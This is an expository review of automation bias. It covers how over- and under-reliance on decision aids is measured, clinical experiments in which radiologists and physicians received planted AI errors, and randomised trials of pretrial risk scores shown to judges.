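Asking for a first judgement may also change the behaviour the researcher wants to observe. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their own first guess, and that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before the advice appears. A radiologist who sees the software's marks from the start, for example, has no first judgement to anchor on. Twenty of the 22 experiments still recorded a first judgement, because neither rate can be calculated without one.

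### Comparison with an ideal user

A perfect score on both rates may be impossible. Schemmer and colleagues note that if a person could detect no pattern in a system's errors, the best policy is to always follow whichever of the two is more accurate on average. That policy still produces harmful switches.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that grading each decision by its outcome leads to contradictions. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a user follows 85 of its outputs, chosen at random. On average, the user follows 68 correct outputs and 17 wrong ones, overrides 12 correct outputs and 3 wrong ones, and so is right in 71 cases. Most of the 29 errors come from following wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance, but the user would make 80 correct decisions by following the system every time.

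Guo and colleagues compare the real user with an ideal one. The ideal user sees the case, the real user's recommendation and the system's, knows how likely each recommendation is to be right in such a case, and chooses the one more likely to be right. Reliance is the share of disagreements between the two recommendations in which a user chooses the system's. Real users over-rely if their share is higher than the ideal user's and under-rely if it is lower.

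The method then divides the person's shortfall into two parts. Let $B$ be the person's actual score and $R$ the ideal user's. Let $R_0$ be the score from always following the better of the two sources, and let $R_m$ be the best possible score for someone who follows the system exactly as often as the real person does. Then

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

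Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

The doctor with the 100 scans disagreed with the system on 30 of them. Suppose 20 of those came from a new scanner, and the system was right on 17 and the doctor on 3. The other 10 came from an old scanner, and the system was right on 3 and the doctor on 7. An ideal user would follow the system on the new scanner's images and the doctor's own view on the old one's. With the 60 scans that both got right, that gives 84 correct decisions. Always following the system gives 80, so the doctor could add at most 4.

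The real doctor switched on 20 of the 30 scans, as often as the ideal user, but ended with only 80 correct decisions. Her reliance loss is zero and her discrimination loss is 100%. By this definition, she neither over-relied nor under-relied, despite her five harmful switches. Even the ideal user would have made three. Telling her to be more sceptical would therefore be poor advice. It would be much better to tell her that the software struggles with the old scanner.

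This definition allows opposite mistakes to cancel out. A doctor who defers too much on one scanner's images and too little on the other's can have a perfect average. The comparison also requires a lot of data, because the researcher has to estimate how often each source is right in each kind of case. If a doctor knows something that the researcher has not recorded, the calculation includes it only through her first recommendation, so the user it treats as ideal may not make the best possible decisions.

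### Comparison groups

When a study hasn't recorded people's first judgements, researchers have to compare groups, and what a difference means depends on the comparison group. A group with no automated advice, such as the pilots who used the traditional checklist, shows how many errors people make without it.

To measure the harm from wrong advice, a trial needs a group that works without advice. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone, 85% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice on the same cases. The two advised groups differ by 30 percentage points, but wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 15. The other 15 are the improvement from correct advice. A trial with only the two advised groups can't separate these effects, so it could find a large gap even if wrong advice does little harm.

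To show that people give special weight to a computer's advice, a researcher needs a third group that receives the same wrong advice from a human. Comparing separate studies is a poor substitute because the tasks, the participants and the quality of the advice may all differ. This limits the comparison by Rosbach and colleagues, who contrast the usual weight of about 0.30 for advice with about 0.45 in a study of algorithmic advice, and take the difference as a sign that people adopt algorithmic advice more readily.

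The choice of participants and AI systems also limits what comparisons can show. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. A lay person's response to a simulated recommendation may be a poor guide to how a radiologist responds to software she has used for years.

### How often the system errs in a trial

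Errors are rare in a good system, which makes them hard to study. If software is wrong on 2% of scans, a radiologist has to read 1,000 scans to see 20 wrong outputs. Researchers therefore plant errors or choose cases on which the system does badly. In the pathology experiment, the errors came from a real AI system that had been trained on only one of the three image collections and was substantially wrong on about half the images.

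A high error rate in the tested system inflates any measure of over-reliance that counts all cases. If users follow 40% of wrong recommendations, a system that is wrong half the time will mislead them in 20 cases out of 100, while one that is wrong 2% of the time will mislead them in fewer than one. The 7% from the pathology experiment is therefore not a forecast of what would happen in a hospital with a more accurate system.

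The share of wrong recommendations that people follow is safer to generalize from a trial to ordinary use, but it can also change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people quickly came to over-rely on a highly accurate system and under-relied on a less accurate one. Participants who see an obvious error every few minutes are likely to become wary. In ordinary use, the software may have been right for weeks, and people may catch fewer of its errors. A trial with frequent errors can therefore overestimate how many mistakes a system will cause and underestimate how readily people will accept each wrong recommendation.

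### Measuring reliance in court

Every measure that grades decisions depends on knowing which recommendations were right, and in pretrial cases courts learn this only for defendants the judge releases. Suppose a tool rates 100 defendants as likely to miss court. The judge releases 40, of whom 10 miss a hearing, and jails the other 60. These figures don't establish that the tool was wrong about three-quarters of the 100 defendants, or that the judge was right to override it, because no one knows how many of the 60 would have missed a hearing if released.

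But the 40 released defendants are not a random sample. If the judge made good use of private information, she released the people who were most likely to come back. The true number who would have missed court could be anywhere from 10, if all the jailed defendants would have appeared, to 70, if none would have. The court records would look the same whether her decisions to jail the other 60 were sound or badly mistaken. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that researchers who study how well these tools predict often pay too little attention to how such outcomes come about.

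A court can withhold the risk score in randomly chosen cases, as a trial in Wisconsin did, and compare judges' decisions with and without it. This shows whether the score changed decisions, but no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so it's harder to say whether the changes were improvements. Researchers can also ask people to predict outcomes from the files of past defendants who were released. The researchers know what happened in these cases, but a file leaves out much of what a judge would notice in a courtroom.

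Knowing what a defendant went on to do does not show that a risk score was wrong. If half the defendants with a certain score come to court, that score is consistent with a defendant either appearing or failing to appear. To count wrong recommendations, researchers have to choose a cutoff above which a score counts as a prediction of failure, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard that choice as a value judgement rather than a matter of fact. Counting correct predictions can also make a useless tool look accurate. If fewer than 5% of people are arrested again, a tool that never predicts an arrest will be right more than 95% of the time.

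Judges have aims besides prediction, so adherence to a recommendation is a poor measure of how much the score influenced them. A better method would be to ask judges to estimate the risk before and after they see the tool's estimate. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court, learns that the tool's estimate is 50%, and revises hers to 45%. She then releases him anyway because the charge is minor. If the report recommended detention, the court would record an override, even though she moved three-quarters of the way to the tool's estimate, a weight of advice of 0.75.

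## What experiments with clinicians show

Clinicians usually do better with decision-support systems than without them. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators*, found this in most of the research they reviewed, which covered several fields but focused on healthcare. They also warned that people often fail to recognise the new errors these systems can introduce. The review predates the AI that now reads scans and the large language models (LLMs) that suggest diagnoses. Researchers have since tested both, often by planting errors in the advice and counting how many clinicians follow them.

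In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced these ratings, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

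| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. A hospital that looked only at those cases would have concluded that experience made no difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but still misread most of the mammograms.

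The drop of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any benefit from right ones, and the two can't be separated because no group worked without suggestions. The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the radiologists were responding to a simulated system rather than one in clinical use.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real software from the company Lunit in *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the AI's marks on the images. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cancer-free cases that it wrongly flagged.

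On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. These misses are omission errors, and the readers had found many of the same tumours by themselves six weeks earlier.

The false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. Unaided, they correctly cleared 21% of the cancer-free cases that the AI flagged, and with the AI they cleared 39%. This figure should have fallen if they had simply obeyed the marks. Perhaps they became less suspicious of everything in the second round, and so found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women. Their results on the 26 cancers that the AI did find would help to settle this, because a general loss of suspicion should have lowered those too. Eye-tracking gives some support to the idea that readers searched less with the AI. On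 the missed cancers, their eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. But the difference is tiny, and people may also search less when they read a case for the second time.

### Physicians with training in AI

Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians who had studied the weaknesses of LLMs would still follow the models' mistakes. The trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

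Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could use conventional resources and read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

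Under the scoring plan in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, for listing findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice.

Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given unmodified advice. They also chose the right top diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

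The raw difference between the two main scores is 11.6 percentage points, but Qazi and colleagues report an adjusted difference of 14.0. An adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that estimates how far apart the groups would be if they were alike in other respects. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 physicians in each, one group can easily end up with more of the better diagnosticians. For example, if the physicians who got flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others given the same advice, the raw difference would understate the effect of the errors by 2.4 points, and a model that accounted for the imbalance would add them back. The adjusted difference is also larger for the top diagnoses, at 18.3 points compared with a raw difference of 14.4.

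The 95% confidence interval for the main result was 8.3 to 19.7 points in the preprint and 9.1 to 18.9 in the later version. In both versions the errors clearly lowered the scores, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of about two.

These averages cover all six vignettes, although only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted difference on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Scores also varied more with flawed advice (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7 without it), as one would expect if physicians did well on half their cases and badly on the rest. The averages also include people who never opened ChatGPT and so never saw the errors.

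Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial does not show how the physicians' scores compared with what they would have scored unaided. If they would have scored 73% unaided, those given flawed advice did about as well overall as they would have without any advice, because their gains on the other vignettes offset their losses on three. The trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It does show that physicians with 20 hours of training could still be misled by errors in advice they did not have to read. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested another remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

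### Wrong advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected to the trial's interpretation. They argued that inaccurate information is known to make diagnoses worse whatever its source, so the result may have nothing to do with automation. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter could mislead a physician in the same way.

To test whether physicians defer more to a machine than to a person, researchers would need to give two groups the same wrong text, telling one that it came from ChatGPT and the other that it came from an experienced colleague. If the ChatGPT group did worse, the difference would be the effect of the machine's authority. A third group, working without advice, would show which vignettes physicians could solve alone, and therefore where they had evidence against the wrong advice.

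An LLM produces long, fluent and confident explanations, while a busy colleague might write a single line. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible but untested that such language makes automation bias more likely. If it does, an experiment that gave both groups identical text would remove part of the LLM's influence. Measuring that part would require a second comparison, with real notes from colleagues.

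The objection is a good argument against any claim that physicians trust ChatGPT more than they would trust a person. It doesn't show that the physicians were free of automation bias, which requires only that someone follows a system despite accessible evidence against it, even if a colleague would have misled them just as badly. But the objection matters a great deal for the remedy, because if physicians are too quick to accept any ready-made diagnosis, a course on the weaknesses of LLMs addresses the wrong problem.

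Other experiments measured how clinicians performed without AI. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions, saw information that supposedly came from an AI system, and assessed the lesions again. When the information was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct treatment plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Jabbour's team also found clinicians' accuracy fell below its baseline, to 61.7%, when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Wrong advice can therefore make clinicians less accurate than they would be alone, which the Pakistani trial could not establish. Neither study isolates the effect of the advice coming from a computer.

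### Labels that outcomes contradict

In the experiments so far, clinicians had to notice that a single recommendation did not fit the case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn from repeated experience that a system was wrong. They recruited 241 working doctors for two experiments through an online survey platform and analysed data from the 223 who passed the control questions.

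Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The screen showed only a label, supposedly from an AI system, that classified the patient as "highly" or "lowly" sensitive to a new drug. The physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Each label appeared for 30 patients, in random order. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

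In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group of patients on a scale from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues treated the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

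| | Useful drug, "highly sensitive" | Useful drug, "lowly sensitive" | Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | Useless drug, "lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Right answer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when they treated patients, and they still believed the labels after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, this would have done real harm. About ten fewer of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients got the drug, and roughly five of those ten stayed ill when they would have recovered with it.

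The physicians' own choices helped hide the mistake. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the "lowly sensitive" ones. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would get better. This difference would arise because more of the "highly sensitive" patients had received the drug, but it would make the labels look correct. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare treated patients only with other treated patients, while keeping count across 60 cases.

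That explanation works less well for the second experiment, where both groups recovered at the same rate whether or not the physician treated them. The average physician left about 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway. This was strong evidence that the drug was useless, yet the physicians gave it a rating of 47 for those patients.

Not all of this error came from the AI. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage who recovered after taking the drug. Many physicians may have reported that percentage and forgotten to subtract the patients who would have recovered without treatment, a mistake people also make without AI. The effect of the labels shows in the gap between the two groups of patients, which was about 20 points in both experiments.

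Even that gap may have little to do with AI itself. Every physician saw labels that supposedly came from an AI system, so Vinas and colleagues could not compare them with labels from another source. In 2025 they had found the same pattern when they gave anonymous internet users the same kind of task without stressing that the classification came from AI. This gives some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection, although the comparison is between separate studies with different participants.

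Physicians' opinions of the AI also made no detectable difference to whether they followed its labels. In the first experiment, they rated its reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the labels significantly more.

Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians' behaviour could have been sensible. The disease was invented, so their medical knowledge didn't help. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody told them that this one was untested. This is a good defence of how they treated the first few patients, but by the sixtieth they had better evidence and were free to rate the drug by what they had seen. Withholding the drug from some patients was also a reasonable way to learn whether it worked, but their ratings should then have reflected what they learned.

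The result does not fit neatly into either form of automation bias. In the strong form, a person attends to the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. The physicians did see every outcome, but most of them probably never worked out that the outcomes contradicted the labels, which is closer to the weak form. Showing people evidence is not enough if they have to do a calculation to see what it means.

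### Good advice, accepted and ignored

Willingness to follow a system also helps patients when the system is right. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. To test for bias, half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about the case, and after each answer they received advice from GPT-4 and could change their minds. Scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman.

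Many of the gains came from the first question, which asked what to do with the patient. The right answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12% of the physicians chose it at first. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have sent the patient home for a week. Sticking too firmly to their first judgements would have been dangerous.

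The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. GPT-4 could not view the patient's heart tracing, so the researchers described it in words. This gave GPT-4 an advantage, because the description included a subtle abnormality that some physicians seem to have missed on the image. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the patient would have been in the same risk category without the abnormality.

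Physicians who changed their answers in this experiment did much the same thing as those who followed the planted errors in Pakistan, but they were given better advice. The quality of that advice can change without warning. When Goh and colleagues gave the same case to ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. A physician who had learned from this case to trust the AI over their own judgment could then have accepted the wrong answer.

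Access to good advice does not always help. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial by many of the same researchers, in which 50 physicians worked on diagnostic cases either with an LLM or with conventional resources only. The LLM did not significantly improve their reasoning scores. Yet the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30), and it also scored higher than the physicians who had access to it.

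That looks like under-reliance, and some physicians may have seen a better answer than their own and rejected it. Others may never have seen the LLM's best answer because they didn't ask the right questions, which would not be under-reliance on the advice they received. In a later trial on treatment decisions, which Goh and colleagues summarise in the heart study, the LLM improved physicians' performance, but physicians with the LLM still did no better than the LLM alone.

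Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that radiologists gave good AI predictions too little weight. This is consistent with the experiments with planted errors, because people who are bad at telling right recommendations from wrong ones can follow too many of the wrong ones and too few of the right ones. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians often could not reliably tell them apart. In the study of skin lesions, right information raised correct diagnoses by 13.2 points in one set of cases and 16.5 in another, while wrong information lowered them by 24. Telling those doctors to trust the AI less would have prevented some of the losses but also lost some of the gains.

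### The role of experience

Experienced clinicians resisted wrong advice better in several of these experiments, though the size of the benefit varied. It was largest in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so 18 times without the AI and 14 times with it, and very experienced readers did so 19 times in both conditions.

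Dratsch and colleagues also found that less experienced radiologists followed the supposed AI more when it suggested too high a category of suspicion. The average score for how far they followed such suggestions was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a clinic, such errors lead to needless tests and worry.

The experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study, however, missed many more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them. This may be because a specialist can respond to a false alarm by examining the marked vessel, recognising a normal variation and dismissing the alarm. When the AI misses a tumour, the reader gets no such prompt and has to keep searching an image that the software has apparently cleared. If this is right, experience protects better against commission errors than omission errors. This idea comes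 from comparing small studies of different diseases, and a single experiment with both kinds of error and readers of all experience levels would test it much better.

Experience with the system may have the opposite effect to clinical experience. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, citing a review by Goddard and colleagues, reports that the evidence conflicts. Clinicians who are experienced and confident in their own decisions rely less on technology, but familiarity with it can dull their vigilance and lead them to doubt their own instincts. Some clinicians have both kinds of experience, such as a radiologist with 20 years' practice who has used nearly faultless software for a year.

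The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* had more than ten years' experience on average, but they made the same mistakes as lay people in the earlier version. This suggests that experience helps mainly by supplying knowledge that conflicts with bad advice. An expert on aneurysms knows what a harmless vessel looks like, but the physicians had no such knowledge of the study's invented disease. Their medical degrees apparently did not make them more sceptical in general.

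Inexperienced clinicians also have the most to gain. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a teaching exercise in which second-year medical students improved most where they had been weakest, but did not reliably distinguish helpful AI influence from harmful. The scoping review found that more experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less than their juniors did. The juniors' greater trust is reasonable on average, since they stand to benefit more, but it doesn't help them decide which individual recommendations to reject.

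### From vignettes to practice

Most of these experiments made participants unusually likely to see a wrong recommendation. They also removed much of what protects patients in a hospital, where a doctor can examine the patient again, order another test, ask a colleague or wait to see what happens. The physicians in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case and a page of text. But doctors on a ward are also interrupted, have other patients waiting and have no researcher watching them. Errors could therefore be more or less common in practice than in the experiments, so the experiments' percentages are poor forecasts of real error rates.

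Clinicians sometimes follow wrong output when treating real patients, not only in experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of software that interprets electrocardiograms. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or to prevent clots, and drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding.

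Evidence on LLMs in routine care is newer and points more towards under-reliance. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a system that ran inside clinicians' everyday electronic records at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. A panel of experienced local physicians reviewed the cases. Clinicians ignored many of the recommendations that would have benefited patients. In a parallel study at the same clinics, they reported losing confidence in the tool when its responses did not fit, so a minority of poor responses reduced the influence of the good ones.

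This problem resembles algorithm aversion, and a vignette experiment lasting about an hour would probably miss it. Clinicians in the Kenyan clinics had time to learn that they could safely ignore the system. Clinicians who use a more accurate system might learn the opposite. The Kenyan result also shows that a low rate of over-reliance can be bad news, because it can mean that clinicians have stopped reading the advice.

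Comparing the quality of human and AI decisions cannot show whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common. In 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic in the United States, reviewers judged the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of cases and the physicians' in 67% (Medical Economics, 2025). The physicians might have done better by following the AI more often. But the comparison does not show whether they had read its recommendations before deciding, and if they hadn't, they were not under-relying on it. To find out, a clinic would have to record when each recommendation appeared, whether the physician opened it, and what the physician had planned to do before reading it.

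## What happens when judges receive risk scores

The first randomised trial of a risk assessment tool in real criminal cases ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. It tested whether seeing a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) changes judges' decisions. The PSA changed decisions in a small share of cases and had no detectable effect on new arrests or missed court dates.

### The trial in Dane County

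*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge could release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return) or require cash bail. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. Prosecutors did not know which number would come next, so they could not steer a case into either group.

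The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest with or without the printout. Defence lawyers sometimes added how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there. The judge therefore had private information in both groups.

The interim data cover 1,891 people arrested in the trial's first year. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the early analysis concerns a single judge. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the counts from which these percentages follow:

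| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The counts show that judges who saw the PSA followed it 75.5% of the time, not 70% as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write. The 70% is how often the judge agreed with recommendations that staff had withheld, so it cannot measure reliance on the tool. The judge and the tool probably agreed so often because both used the same criminal record.

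The judge disagreed with 30.1% of the PSA's recommendations when they were withheld and 24.5% when they were shown. Showing the PSA therefore reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.7 to 9.5), or a little under a fifth.

The judge required cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it did not. These two changes almost cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail changed little. This helps explain why Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had little overall impact on the judge's decisions.

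### Did the decisions improve?

Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have attended court and avoided arrest on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested again. Nobody can count the first kind directly, because we can't observe what defendants given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

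Random assignment gets around part of this problem. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 530 of them without the PSA and to 520 with it, the PSA has led to 10 more cases of unnecessary cash bail, whatever the unknown number is. The error rate in each group remains unknown, but the difference between them does not. For new arrests, it is

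$$\text{change in error rate} = \Delta(\text{signature bond, new arrest}) - \Delta(\text{signature bond, no new arrest})$$

where $\Delta$ is the share of all cases with the PSA minus the share without it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the judge's errors, but the trial could have missed a real one. Putting Imai and colleagues' counts for new arrests into the formula gives an error rate 1.7 percentage points lower with the PSA, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, and their adjustments for defendants' characteristics may have narrowed the margin somewhat. But even if the 5.6% of decisions that moved towards the PSA had all been mistakes, the error rate would have risen by only 5.6 points, which a trial of this size would probably have missed.

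When given the PSA, the judge overrode it 232 times, mostly to be more lenient. In 162 of those cases, the judge set a signature bond where the PSA had recommended cash bail. Following the PSA every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. In the published version of the analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge's decisions were better than the tool's if one unnecessary use of cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond that ends in a new arrest. At lower ratios, it is unclear from the data which was better.

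This makes it hard to call the overrides under-reliance, at least for anyone who considers unnecessary bail a serious harm. But it doesn't show that the judge overrode the PSA in the right cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant evidence that seeing the PSA helped the judge do so.

### The complete results

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers the whole trial and several judicial officers, whom the county calls commissioners. It reports modest but statistically significant shifts towards the tool's recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available, against 58% when it was not. Most of the difference was a rise in bail of $500 or less, from 19% to 30%.

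Behaviour after release did not change. In the group with the PSA, 28% of cases involved new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the group without it. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail before trial, or racial disparities.

They offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would stay out of trouble with a demand for bail but not with a signature bond. If the other 95% would do the same either way, even very bad bail decisions would barely change the crime figures. The lack of visible harm is therefore weak evidence about whether commissioners relied on the PSA too much.

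If the scores really do predict poorly, that suggests commissioners relied on them too much. When commissioners saw a score of 5, about 13 more people in every 100 had to pay for their release, but a score that barely separates reliable defendants from unreliable ones is a weak reason to demand money.

The results can be interpreted in other ways. The accuracy check left out people who stayed in jail until their cases ended, so the tool may predict better than it seems to. Commissioners may also have followed the recommendation because it reflected the county's bail policy. The lawyers on both sides received the same printout, so the tool may have influenced commissioners partly through the lawyers' arguments.

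A hearing reported by the Associated Press (2019) shows one way the tool could influence decisions without dominating them. The defendant was accused of throwing a woman to the floor and punching her, and he had missed a court date. After the lawyers argued about cash bail, the presiding officer called it "a close call" and followed the PSA by ordering a signature bond. If commissioners mainly use the tool to settle close calls, it will change few decisions. This would not be automation bias, because the officer had heard both sides and found them evenly balanced, but the tool is useful as a tiebreaker only if it carries some information.

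### Who overrides well

Most other evidence comes from court records and suggests that judges differ greatly in how well they choose when to override a tool.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail cases in which judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. The study relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore receive similar defendants, so the behavior of people released by a lenient judge is some evidence of how those jailed by a strict judge would have behaved. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and about 10% did better.

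To find out why, the researchers collected facts from case reports that the algorithm lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that the better judges were significantly less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this predicted little. Both groups used information the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges used information that improved prediction. The sample had only 62 judges, so this explanation is less certain than the finding that most overrides did not help.

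Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human decisions and machine predictions*, found similar problems among judges who had not seen the researchers' algorithm. These judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as defendants with a predicted risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk people who faced minor charges and too strict with low-risk people who faced serious ones. A model that imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their usual policy consistently.

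In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, using the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data and estimated that at least a fifth of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. In Dane County, however, always following the PSA would have produced more unnecessary bail. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model, while the PSA adds up points for nine facts, so the case for deferring to the model may not extend to the PSA.

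Judges' overrides can also differ by race. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) studied Kentucky before and after a 2011 law that made release without payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges departed from that default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Overrides can therefore bring back disparities that a uniform recommendation might have reduced.

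In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a tool used in Virginia to recommend alternatives to jail or prison for some convicted people. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the paper, judges frequently departed from the tool's recommendations, and age, marriage and employment were associated with more lenient departures. Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations alone would explain. Judges may have shown some of the leniency out of mercy rather than because they disagreed with the tool's prediction.

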